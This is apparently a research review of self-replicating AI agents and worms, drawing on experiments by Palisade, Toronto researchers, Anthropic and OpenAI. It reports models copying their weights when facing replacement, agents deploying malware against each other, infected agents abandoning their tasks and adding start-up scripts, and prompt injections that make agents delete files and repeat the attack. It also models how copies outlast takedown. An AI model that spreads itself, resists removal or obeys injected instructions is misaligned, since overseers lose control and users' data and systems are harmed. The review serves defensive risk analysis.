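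Palisade's results address part of this. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of sending them from one machine to the next, though nobody had suggested this. A download from a well-known site is no smaller than a transfer between two of a company's own servers, but it probably looks less suspicious. The objection also applies much more strongly to the largest models than to one with 27 billion parameters. There is no real disagreement about human attackers, since Air and colleagues list people who deliberately release AI worms as one of the two dangers their results are relevant to.

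### A worm whose copies share a model

The month after Palisade's paper, Jonas Guan, Nicolas Papernot and other researchers, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, described a worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They tested it on a more varied network of 33 hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and internet-connected devices. Each host had weaknesses common in company networks. The researchers isolated the network, released the worm on one machine and left it alone for seven days. They repeated this 15 times.

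On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 of the 33 hosts (70%) and installed itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper also gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8%, apparently because it divides by the number of vulnerabilities found instead of the number of hosts. The longest line of descent reached seven generations.

The worm gets around the memory problem by installing the full model only on infected machines with a suitable processor. On a weaker machine, such as a camera or an office computer, it installs only the harness, which sends queries to an infected machine that has the model. This lets the worm use devices that cannot run a language model themselves. However, not all of the 20.4 hosts had independent copies. The copies on weak machines would stop working if defenders cleaned every infected machine that held the model.

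The model was an open one from 2025, small enough to run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Earlier studies had judged such models too weak. They lose track of passwords they have found, repeat failed attacks and write code with errors. The Toronto team argues that they mainly lack information, because a small model may correctly identify a server as vulnerable but lack the information needed to write the attack. The harness supplies that information when needed. It also splits each decision into separate calls to the model, which plan the next step, check the plan, choose a tool and assess progress.

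Most individual attacks still failed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, gives success rates of about 80% for finding a vulnerability, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for replicating afterwards, which multiply to about 37%. The worm still reached 62% of the hosts because when one copy failed on a machine, another could attempt it later, possibly with a different approach. Clark also notes that the worm had ready-made tools for the replication step. Its 88% is therefore not comparable with Palisade's results, where the agents had to work out the copying and installation themselves.

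The worm read published security warnings to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only in 2026, after its model's training data ended. Earlier worms often relied on flaws that their victims could have fixed months before. A worm that turns each new warning into an attack within days would leave organisations much less time to fix the flaw.

The experiment is strong evidence that a model can spread this way, but not that models tend to, because the researchers designed the harness for spreading and the model did what it was set up to do. They withheld most of the design, including much of the harness, so that criminals could not copy it. As a result, other scientists can't yet check how much of the success came from the model and how much from the researchers' design. The university is working on a way to give vetted researchers access. The result could also understate or overstate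 how well such a worm would spread in practice. The team chose not to make the worm hide its activity, and a criminal would surely add some concealment, but a well-defended network would catch many of these attacks.

### Household devices

Palisade's agents needed a data-centre processor on every host, and the Toronto worm needed at least some such processors. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman argue that small models may be months away from being able to spread without them, across devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. They expect the spread would be slow, with the number of copies doubling over a period of days, but hard to stop because there is no central point to shut off.

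Their evidence comes from several experiments, which Tom's Hardware describes in detail in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. In one, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to get a model running on nine types of hardware, including Apple computers, small Nvidia boards and a PC with a gaming graphics card. It succeeded on eight, so the flexibility that sets AI agents apart from older worms extends to unfamiliar hardware.

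In another experiment, the researchers bought 15 unbranded TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for about $55 apiece. The researchers, rather than an agent, divided the model Gemma4-26B-A4B among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of text) per second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

The replication test used eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud. The agent ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. Starting from one device, it had to reach the others through a connection the researchers had left unprotected, transfer the files and get a model running on each. In four of five trials it reached all eight devices, and in the other it reached seven. The researchers had removed some security steps, according to the Straits Times report on the study, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

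GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because its file takes up more than a terabyte and the simulated devices could not hold it. On each device it left Llama 3.1 8B, a model about ninety times smaller. Switching off the server would have ended the spread, because Llama could not have carried on alone. Under the definition of replication used here, the devices did not receive new copies of the agent. The trials show that a large model can direct the whole sequence when told to.

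No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Some could ask a larger model for help but made no good use of this. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Small error rates compound over a long task, so an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps in a row only 36% of the time.

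At present, the models that can reliably replicate are far too big for cheap devices. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 would take up 372 gigabytes, enough to fill the entire memory of 93 of the TV boxes.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to close this gap soon. They extrapolated small models' past improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculated that a model of about 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. This assumes that models with the same general score are equally good at replicating. The Fudan study partly supports that assumption, since models with greater general ability tended to replicate more successfully. Palisade's figures also show fast progress at a fixed size, from no working copies with Qwen3.5-35B to a 13% success rate with its successor. But a general score may be a poor measure of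 whether a small model can avoid mistakes over a long sequence of steps, which small models are bad at now.

Even if the projection proves right, 30 billion parameters at half a byte each take up 15 gigabytes. A home computer with a good graphics card could hold a model that size, but a TV box could not. Several boxes would have to share it, and they would run it extremely slowly. Conventional malware takes seconds to set up on a new host, while Anthropic estimates that, at TV-box speed, setting up a model would take 28 to 51 hours if Qwen3.5-9B did the work and 71 to 150 hours if Gemma4-26B-A4B did.

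Tom's Hardware considers the threat impractical for now, largely for this reason. Anthropic had compared a possible AI botnet with Kimwolf, a real one that infected more than two million devices, many of them TV boxes. A network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, but together they would produce only as much output as about 40 data-centre processors. Tom's Hardware adds that boxes sharing a model would have to exchange data constantly, which would make them easy to detect, and that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take around 6,300 years of agent work.

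The process would be faster than that last figure suggests, because the copies work at the same time. One copy needs 21 doublings to become two million, which would take about nine weeks at three days per doubling if nobody removed any copies and there were always enough vulnerable devices. The low computing power is a better objection, because an attacker who wanted 40 data-centre processors could rent them with far less trouble.

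Anthropic replies that a real replicator could use better hardware where it found any, download weights from public sites, and leave many of its hosts without a model, as the Toronto worm does. Tom's Hardware itself suggests a mixed design in which ordinary code does the routine work and a model runs only when something unexpected happens. Such a worm would avoid most of the delay. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, also considers the threat less novel than it seems.

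Later copies might also get better at the work without a better model. Anthropic had instances of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for their successors about the problems they had during set-up. The success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The notes are only text, so they add almost nothing to a copy's size. They could make up for part of the weakness of small models, much as the Toronto team's harness did.

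### Copying without instructions

In all the main experiments, the agents copied themselves, or tried to, because researchers had told them to. There is much less evidence on how likely agents are to start copying themselves without being told, and most of it comes from situations that researchers set up to test this. Anthropic says that no fully autonomous rogue replicator exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

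Air and colleagues cite two studies in which models tried to copy themselves. Meinke and others found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. In 2025, Zhang and others gave models control of a group of machines and put the models under operational pressure, and over half tried to replicate. Such attempts may have an innocent explanation, since starting more copies of a program is a normal way to handle heavy demand.

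Conflict between agents can also lead them to use self-replicating code. Anthropic ran three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each one to port a shared program to a different programming language. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the agents, whose goals were incompatible, deployed self-replicating malware against each other. Anthropic had designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it says it had already seen in real use. The agents spread malware rather than copies of Claude, but nobody had asked them to do so, so they had a propensity to use replicating code when it helped with their task.

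The models' refusals in Palisade's tests offer some evidence in the other direction. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, even though the researchers had told them to go ahead and often described the job as a security test or a competition. But Opus 4.6, by far the best at the task, refused in only 4 of 40 runs, and Qwen3.6-35B never refused. Refusals also protect least when a model's weights are public, because an attacker can reword the instruction until the model complies, switch to a model that refuses less, or retrain one so that it never refuses.

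## Agents and instructions that spread without copying a model

An agent can spread without copying a whole model if it copies only the text files that define it and uses a model that somebody else runs. A piece of text can also spread between existing agents if each agent that reads it passes it on.

### Agents that copy only their own files

An agent built on OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source assistant, would need to copy only a handful of text files to spread, because anyone can download the harness. These files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. They include SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character and aims, and MEMORY.md, which holds its notes. The harness loads files like these whenever the agent wakes. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, it wakes the agent about every 30 minutes, even if nobody has sent a message.

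In March 2026, Egg Syntax argued in *Personality Self-Replicators* that agents of this kind could start spreading out of control sooner than agents that carry their own model. One reason is that their files total about 50 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of the size of the 54-gigabyte model described earlier. A connection that takes over an hour to send that model could send the files in a few thousandths of a second.

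Egg Syntax then argues that starting the copy is easy too. Suppose a user asks her agent to copy itself to a cloud server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login details to rent the server, downloads the public harness, adds its own files and starts the new agent. This example is harmless because she asked for the copy and can switch it off. The danger begins when the owner stops paying attention or the copy runs somewhere no person controls.

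The copy also has to pay for its server and its use of a model. Some companies offer small servers free, and some users give their agents a credit card number. Later the agent would need its own income, from odd jobs, donations or scams. Egg Syntax concedes that many attempts by agents to earn money fail, and that hype makes the successes hard to verify.

Such an agent would be hard to notice, because to a hosting company it looks like any other web program that calls a language model. Agents also add to their own files as they work, so copies would differ, and selection would favour those that spread best. Egg Syntax thinks no earlier replicator has combined such easy copying with the ability to adapt.

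The post compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, a real loss of money, time and trust but no threat to civilisation. Moltbunker, the project that prompted the post, had promised agents a hosting network with no central gatekeeper, but the post calls it a probable cryptocurrency scam. In the comments, Egg Syntax put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams that people start themselves, mainly because open models were still bad at long tasks, so the first such agents would depend on a few companies that could cut them off. Egg Syntax also credited RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of replication tests, with describing the threat a year earlier.

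Several commenters doubted that agents would do this even if they could. One, who was running an OpenClaw agent, found it passive and constantly asking permission. This commenter thought the only models good enough to keep such an agent going would refuse to help it spread, but expected open models to remove that protection within six to nine months. That period ends around the end of 2026, and the estimate looks about right for capability, since the open-weight model GLM-5.2 has already directed a whole copying sequence in Anthropic's tests. Egg Syntax replied that it hardly matters whether someone starts an agent's line of copies on purpose or through a careless prompt. This is a good reply to the idea that passive models protect us from malicious people, but passive models should still make accidents rarer.

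Another commenter said the agents they had used could hardly ever pass CAPTCHAs. RepliBench found a similar weakness with identity checks. Egg Syntax's claim that the technical side is trivial therefore seems too strong for an agent that has to open new accounts, though it holds for one that already has its owner's passwords.

The price of using a leading model is another obstacle, though it may affect how these agents spread more than whether they do. One commenter estimated that a single ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, would buy about 500 million tokens of model use. A parent agent could give all of it to one copy or divide it among a hundred, with 5 million tokens each. Agents are bad at keeping their money, so dividing it would be safer. The commenter expected large numbers of incompetent agents running feeble scams, and gave a 50% chance that they would appear by the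 end of 2026.

Others thought Egg Syntax was too relaxed, because no provider can stop an agent that can switch between model companies and fall back on an open model when they all refuse it. Egg Syntax agreed that the threat would then merge with that of agents that copy whole models, but doubted that evolution would necessarily make such agents dangerous, since many lineages die out. The post presents no experiments but proposes some useful ones, such as testing whether an agent can keep a copy of itself running for a week, and how often it tries to without being told.

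*Persona self replication experiment*, which appeared the following month, tested whether a character could move between models through training instead of copied files. The researchers started with an "awakened" persona, a character that users in online communities had drawn out of chatbots, and trained GPT-4o to support it. They then had the persona direct the training of an unmodified GPT-4o, and later of Llama-3.3-70B, a very different model. The persona carried over to both, and the original had trouble telling the GPT-4o copy from itself, though that is a rather soft measure of success. The method also needs access to a model's training, which only the developer can provide for a closed model like GPT-4o.

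### Hidden instructions that copy themselves

Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider puts instructions into something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent obeys them. It works because the model receives its principal's instructions and the outside material as one text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes it as social engineering, like phishing emails. OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

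Injected instructions can spread if they include an order to repeat them in the agent's output. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), researchers at the Technion in Israel and the software company Intuit, demonstrated this in *Here Comes The AI Worm* with Morris II, which they named after the 1988 worm. They built a set of email assistants that stored incoming messages and looked up relevant ones before writing a reply. When an assistant retrieved a malicious email from its store, the model copied the instructions into its reply, along with the user's confidential data, and the reply went into the next assistant's store. An early version of the work, whose abstract Schneier reproduced in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, also covered spam.

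Researchers have since found similar flaws in commercial products. The security company Radware reported that an email with hidden text could make ChatGPT use a connected inbox to send the attack onward. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025 without explaining how, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

*A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes how Håkon Måløy hid instructions for Copilot, the assistant built into Word, in a document as tiny white text on a white background. Readers can't see the text, but Copilot reads it because it ignores colour and size. When somebody uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot carries out the instructions and copies them into the new file. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, and two attempts to fix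 it failed. Måløy published after 144 days with no fix in place, but withheld the hidden text. The worm spreads slowly because it depends on people reusing each other's documents, but such reuse is very common in offices.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". It had found the injections in June with GPT-Red, an internal model that it trains to attack its other models in order to make them more resistant. OpenAI had searched for such injections deliberately. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the company as saying that it had added a goal to the attacker's training that each injection also had to make the target repeat it somewhere public.

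In the simplest case, a user asked an assistant to answer an email and arrange a training session. Hidden text in the email contained instructions to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole message. The assistant did both, so its reply contained the hidden text too. Other cases did more damage. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes one agent that a fake system warning led to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file, and another that removed a security check from a program's build script. The vulnerable models in these tests were internal versions of GPT-5.4-mini and, in a longer attack through the office messaging service Slack, GPT-5.5.

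All of this happened in simulated environments, and OpenAI reported no sign of such an attack anywhere else. As Cross points out, the published examples show only one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents. OpenAI expects training on these injections to make its future models more resistant to them. That should help, but some attacks will probably still get through. About 3.8% of the stronger injections still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

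### Ideas that agents pass on openly

Morris II relied on a store that kept every message word for word. In August 2026, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellowship programme studied whether agents would pass on an idea simply because another agent had persuaded them to adopt it (*Mind Viruses*, 2026). They developed their texts by a kind of artificial selection. An AI model wrote a batch of candidates, the researchers measured how well each one spread, and the model varied the best of them for the next round. They used the open model Kimi K2.5 for this because Claude models refused.

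In their first experiment, six agents shared a programming project. The researchers gave one of them a prompt with an idea and an urge to spread it, and allowed it only to message the others. They tried four ideas, from a love of whales to AI supremacy over humans, and counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end.

The harmless ideas spread among nearly all the models. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach the group only through one intermediary.

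Infected agents stopped doing their work. A group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, though they had no email. Gemini agents with the AI supremacy text wrote manifestos, added start-up scripts that would bring the message back, and wrote programs to paste it into other files. They often discussed converting or "purging" agents that had not joined. But they ran network commands in only 1 of 20 trials, to probe the cloud machine they were running on. Nothing they did caused real harm. The start-up scripts are more worrying than the manifestos because they were fairly common and could have outlasted the conversation.

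The second experiment tested whether a text could keep spreading through a long chain of agents. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written to their files. The set-up imitated OpenClaw, including an editable SOUL.md. The researchers infected the first agent, let it meet several uninfected ones, and then had the newly infected agents meet others, for up to ten steps.

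Some texts carried an idea, while others carried an action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, deleting a user's files, or running an unknown program from the internet. The researchers bred a version of each action text that spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first agent infected 61% of the agents it met. After that, the rate of spread depended on where the text was saved. The 88% of infected agents that had it in SOUL.md passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that had it in another file passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they overlooked it on waking and never brought it up.

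If an infected agent converts a proportion *p* of the agents it meets, the number of infected agents grows only if each meets more than 1/*p* others. The two rates average about 50%, so two meetings per agent would keep the number steady and three would make it grow. With an injection that worked 3.8% of the time, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, each agent would have to meet more than 26 others for the number to grow. Agents can reach that many others more easily by email than by conversation, so a low success rate gives less protection when an infected agent can write to a whole address book.

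Ideas were less stable than actions, because each agent put them in its own words. After several steps, a text about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on Linux and ordinary processors. It still spread, but it no longer promoted what its author wanted. The breeding process solved this by favouring texts with instructions to copy them word for word. Many texts also had a mystical, science-fiction tone. They had it from the start, so it came mainly from the model that wrote them. Removing this tone made the harmful texts somewhat less effective.

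More capable models tended to resist better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the agent that was supposed to start the chain deleted the text and warned its partner. GPT-5.4 was an exception, about as easy to infect with the action texts as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The most effective defence was also the easiest to add, a paragraph in SOUL.md warning about self-spreading ideas. It stopped infection almost completely, and breeding new texts to overcome the warning did not help. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text. Having work to do also limited the spread, because infected agents got distracted and failed to pass the message on.

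The result shows that such texts can spread under favourable conditions. In this case, most of the agents woke up with nothing to do and a partner already waiting, and they could rewrite their own standing instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but failed to breed a text that spread through its posts. The agents trusted posts less, and other posts diluted the message. The researchers had moderate success only after adding conventional malware that overwrote SOUL.md directly. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at such texts, none very successful.

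### Whether a spreading instruction is an agent

A text by itself is not an agent, because it has no model, tools or memory and does nothing until a harness feeds it to a model. It is closer to a computer virus in the strict sense, which needs another program to carry it. Infecting an existing agent only changes what that agent is working towards and doesn't increase the number of agents.

Yet the text does well on the four tests for persistence, so a spreading instruction can persist like a virus-like agent without being an agent itself. It stays in the agents' files after its author has gone. If one owner wipes an agent, copies elsewhere remain and can infect it again. The text can persist even if nobody wants what it does. Only the loss of a provider is likely to stop it, and only if most of the agents carrying it use the same model.

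The distinction no longer holds when a text replaces all of SOUL.md, as often happened with Gemini 3 Flash in the chain experiment. The receiving agent then has the sender's character and aims, and if it also took on the sender's memory, little would distinguish the two. That would be very close to what Egg Syntax describes, except that the agent wouldn't need to rent a server or open an account, because the victim's owner already pays for both. The owner would see no change in which agent was running, which machine it ran on, or the monthly bill.

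The table sets these two forms beside the copying of whole models.

| What spreads | Approximate size | What it still depends on | Who could cut it off | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's weights, with a harness | 13.5 gigabytes for a compressed 27-billion-parameter model; over a terabyte for GLM-5.2 | Machines with enough memory, and a way into them | Owners of the machines and networks, but no model provider | Working copies, and short chains of them, on deliberately weak targets |
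| An agent's own files | About 50 kilobytes | A model that somebody else runs, a server, and money or free accounts | Model providers, hosting companies and payment services | Egg Syntax's argument, and RepliBench's tests of separate steps |
| An instruction | Two sentences or more | Existing agents that read it, obey it and can send messages or write files | Owners of the agents, developers who train models to refuse, and operators of email or messaging services | Chains of up to ten steps in simulation; single copies in OpenAI's tests; flaws in ChatGPT and Copilot; no very successful spread on Moltbook |

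## When copies outlast attempts to remove them

Removing one copy of an agent achieves little if another soon replaces it. A lineage, meaning an original agent and all the copies descended from it, can outlast every machine it has run on. Qu and colleagues argue that a lineage persists when its spawn rate (how fast new working copies appear) exceeds its takedown rate (how fast existing ones disappear).

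Only copies that run count towards the spawn rate, so an agent that starts a hundred installations and completes two has spawned two. The takedown rate has to include every way of losing a copy, such as crashes, broken machines and unpaid bills, as well as deliberate removal.

The condition correctly describes the average outcome, but it leaves out chance, the number of copies at the start, the limited supply of machines and the possibility of losing all the copies at once. A birth-and-death model, which biologists use for small populations, shows how much these matter.

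### A birth-and-death model

Suppose each copy makes new copies at an average rate of *s* a day and disappears at an average rate of *d* a day, whatever happens to the others. If there are *n* copies at the start, the expected number after *t* days is

*n* × e^((*s* − *d*)*t*)

where e is about 2.718. The expected number grows if *s* is larger than *d* and shrinks if it is smaller, which is Qu and colleagues' condition.

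At hypothetical rates of 0.3 new copies and 0.2 takedowns per existing copy per day, the expected number of copies doubles about every seven days. Even so, a lineage that starts with one copy has a two-thirds chance of dying out.

The calculation starts with a single copy, which disappears before making another with probability 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.4. Otherwise it makes a second copy, and the lineage then dies out only if the descendants of both copies do. If *q* is the chance that a single copy's lineage eventually dies out, then *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*². The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the correct one when copies spawn faster than they disappear. In general, the chance is *d*/*s* for one copy and (*d*/*s*)^*n* for *n* copies. With ten copies, it falls to about 1.7%.

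The average is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens. A lineage that starts with one copy has an expected size of 20 after thirty days, but about 66% of such lineages will have died out by then, and the survivors will average 58 copies each.

In the model, if an agent escapes with three copies running, its lineage has a 30% chance of dying out by luck alone, against 1.7% with ten. This gives defenders a strong reason to act early. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, suggests capping the number of copies, the resources they use and their total spending. A cap helps only if something the agent can't change enforces it.

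Defenders can also make a lineage shrink by shortening the life of each copy. At a takedown rate of 0.2, a copy lasts five days on average and makes 1.5 new ones. If defenders cut its average life to three days, it would make 0.9, too few to replace the copies removed. Epidemiologists use a similar number, R0, for how many people one infected person infects in a population with no immunity. Karl Ulrich, of the University of Pennsylvania, proposes limits on software replication modelled on R0. Checking software against such a limit before its release would be hard, because the number of new copies each copy makes depends on how quickly people remove them.

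A lineage that fails Qu and colleagues' condition can still last for months. For example, if there were a thousand copies at the start, and each copy spawned new ones at a rate of 0.2 a day and disappeared at a rate of 0.3 a day, the last copy would typically disappear after about two months.

### Limits, competition and shared weaknesses

The simple model assumes that there is always another suitable host. If there are instead 3,000 hosts, and copying onto an occupied one fails, the spawn rate falls as the hosts fill up. With the rates used above, growth stops when a third of the hosts are occupied, at about 1,000 copies. If owners also repair the security flaw when they remove a copy, the supply of hosts shrinks and the lineage may run out of them. An agent that can find new flaws, or turn published warnings into attacks as the Toronto worm did, can replenish that supply.

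Copies also compete with one another. Morris's worm installed itself repeatedly on the same machines, which slowed them down and led people to notice it. Agents that earn money to cover their own running costs would compete for customers. The forum essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical agent that takes freelance programming jobs and copies itself whenever it has enough money. After six months, it has thousands of descendants bidding for too few jobs, and some lineages go bankrupt. The essay presents this as an illustration rather than a prediction, but the mechanism is plausible. Through such competition, the takedown rate can rise with the number of copies even if no defender does anything.

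The most important assumption is that copies disappear independently. But copies may share a password, a wallet or a model provider, or have the same flaw in their software, so one action could disable all of them.

Suppose we add to the earlier rates a 1% chance each day that someone takes such an action. The average takedown rate rises to about 0.21, still well below the spawn rate of 0.3, so the lineage meets Qu and colleagues' condition and its expected size keeps growing. But the lineage is now certain to end eventually. Even a very large one has only a 50% chance of lasting ten weeks and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. The expected size grows only because the few lineages that have not yet been removed become very large.

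Air and colleagues note that defenders cannot contain a self-spreading agent at a single point, because they have to disable every copy. This holds for the copies in their experiment in one important respect, since each carried its own weights. But such copies could still share a flaw that let defenders into all of them. Repairing the flaw that lets copies into host machines is less effective, because it stops new copies from getting in that way but does not necessarily remove those already there.

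### Palisade's simulated outbreak

Palisade Research, which ran the hacking and copying experiment, also built a public simulator that projects its results forward. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the measured copying times and success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. With Claude Opus as the attacker, it produced 13,000 simulated copies in twelve hours, which implies that the number doubled about every 53 minutes. In the birth-and-death model, defenders would have to remove copies within an average of about 76 minutes to stop growth at that speed.

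Growth that fast would quickly use up the hosts. Another twelve hours at the same rate would produce 169 million copies. Palisade ran Qwen3.5-122B, the model Opus installs, on two data-centre processors, so even the first 13,000 copies would need 26,000 of these processors on machines the agents could break into.

The figure also seems to depend on every copy attacking as well as Opus does. Copies running on Qwen would succeed much less often, and Anthropic could cut off any that sent their requests to Opus instead.

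Palisade calls the result an upper limit, since real defences would stop most attempts. But a low success rate gives only limited protection. In one version of Palisade's experiment, the agents had to launch each new generation themselves, and Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of the 32 runs that it did not refuse. At that rate, a copy needs an average of 16 attempts to replace itself. The Decoder reports an average of about 50 minutes for each successful step in Palisade's chain across four countries. If every attempt took that long, 16 would take just over thirteen hours. An agent with plenty of easy targets could therefore keep spreading unless defenders found its copies within about half a day. Palisade's experiment did not measure how quickly defenders would find them, which matters at least as much as how often the agent succeeds.

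Other researchers have started to include removal in their tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a scenario in which an automated process periodically frees up resources by shutting down services that an agent has deployed. This lets researchers study whether an agent copies itself under pressure. Human defenders would be harder for an agent to cope with, since they could investigate how the copies got in and look for a weakness the copies share.

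### METR's 2024 argument about rogue replication

Concern about lineages of this kind predates the experiments. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, introduced its "rogue replication threat model" in 2024. Air and colleagues write that METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this danger as a population of agents that sustains itself, outlives its original task and continues without any principal's authorisation. No single organisation has the authority to shut down such a population everywhere.

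*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on METR's analysis to argue that most dangerous capabilities make existing risks worse, but replication could put an AI system beyond human control altogether. On this view, monitoring requests to models and shutting down servers become ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably.

Shutting down servers still works against a spreading agent if people do it faster than new copies appear. Monitoring requests to a company's model can also stop an agent that depends on that model.

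In 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* judged replication to be some way off. METR had found that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks lasting about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while estimates suggested that replication required completing tasks lasting weeks. The same year, Black and colleagues concluded that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication.

Palisade's later chain of three copies took under three hours, so copying alone does not require weeks of work. The estimate of weeks may still be about right for the other work METR described, including finding resources and staying ahead of people trying to shut the agents down. No copying experiment has shown a lineage doing this for weeks against active defenders. But GPT-5's result is now a poor guide to the best models, which can do much longer tasks.

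While models got better at replication, AI companies gave it less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for any model capable of autonomous replication. The 2024 version turned the capability into a checkpoint that didn't by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model. Palisade's results are a reason to reconsider these changes, though the companies may think other capabilities are more dangerous.

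### Copies that differ from one another

The model has so far treated all copies as equally good at spreading and avoiding removal. If copies differ in these abilities and pass on their differences, attempts to remove them can change how common those differences are in the lineage.

Suppose there are a thousand copies of an agent, each spawning new copies at a rate of 0.2 a day. Defenders take down 990 of them at a rate of 0.3 per copy per day, but the other ten can hide, which cuts their takedown rate to 0.1. The average rates suggest that the lineage will die out. The total does fall at first, to about 200 after 23 days, and the defenders may well think they are winning. But by then half the remaining copies are ones that hide, and their number is still growing. After sixty days there are about 4,000 copies, nearly all of them able to hide. These rates are again only illustrative. Similar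 selection makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

This is evolution by natural selection, which according to the biologist Richard Lewontin requires that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring inherit the differences. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of variation.

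The copies in Palisade's chain across four countries varied little either, since each received the same weights and a copy of the original prompt. But AI agents can easily vary by rewriting their own instructions and notes. In the forum essay about freelance agents, the first agent notices that it keeps repeating itself while fixing errors, so it tells its copy to log every attempted fix. The copy then solves its first bug at half the cost. A real model improved similarly in Anthropic's experiment with notes passed between generations.

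Biological organisms mostly have to wait for useful random mutations. Agents could pass on what they have learned and improve their methods by design, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They could also share improvements with unrelated agents. Boudry and Friederich argue that such sharing makes the agents' evolution less like natural selection because it tangles lines of descent. That may be worse for defenders, since a trick for avoiding removal could spread well beyond the lineage that discovered it.

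Selection doesn't always produce a variant that gets past a defence. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not breed a text that overcame a written warning, though they controlled the selection and ran it for a limited time.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether an agent and the system around it could evolve. They would check for five things:

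- whether it can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can change them, for example by rewriting or retraining itself
- whether something favours some variants over others, such as profit, popularity or success at avoiding removal
- whether it has access to an outside environment, such as the web or cloud services

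An agent needs a combination of these to become an evolving lineage, and testing the model alone would miss some of them. Among other limits, Rana and Singh want developers to make agent variants "signed and revocable", so that someone can identify a variant and withdraw its permission to run. This would deliberately give copies a shared weakness. An agent on a stranger's machine could still evade revocation if neither the machine nor the agent's harness checked for permission.

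### Breeding and going feral

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He expected competition to favour selfish systems over time.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more cautious about how far this has gone. Their paper *Evolvable AI*, which appeared in April 2026, distinguishes two kinds of evolution. In a breeder scenario, people choose which systems reproduce and what counts as success. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and whatever survives there spreads. They warn that AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

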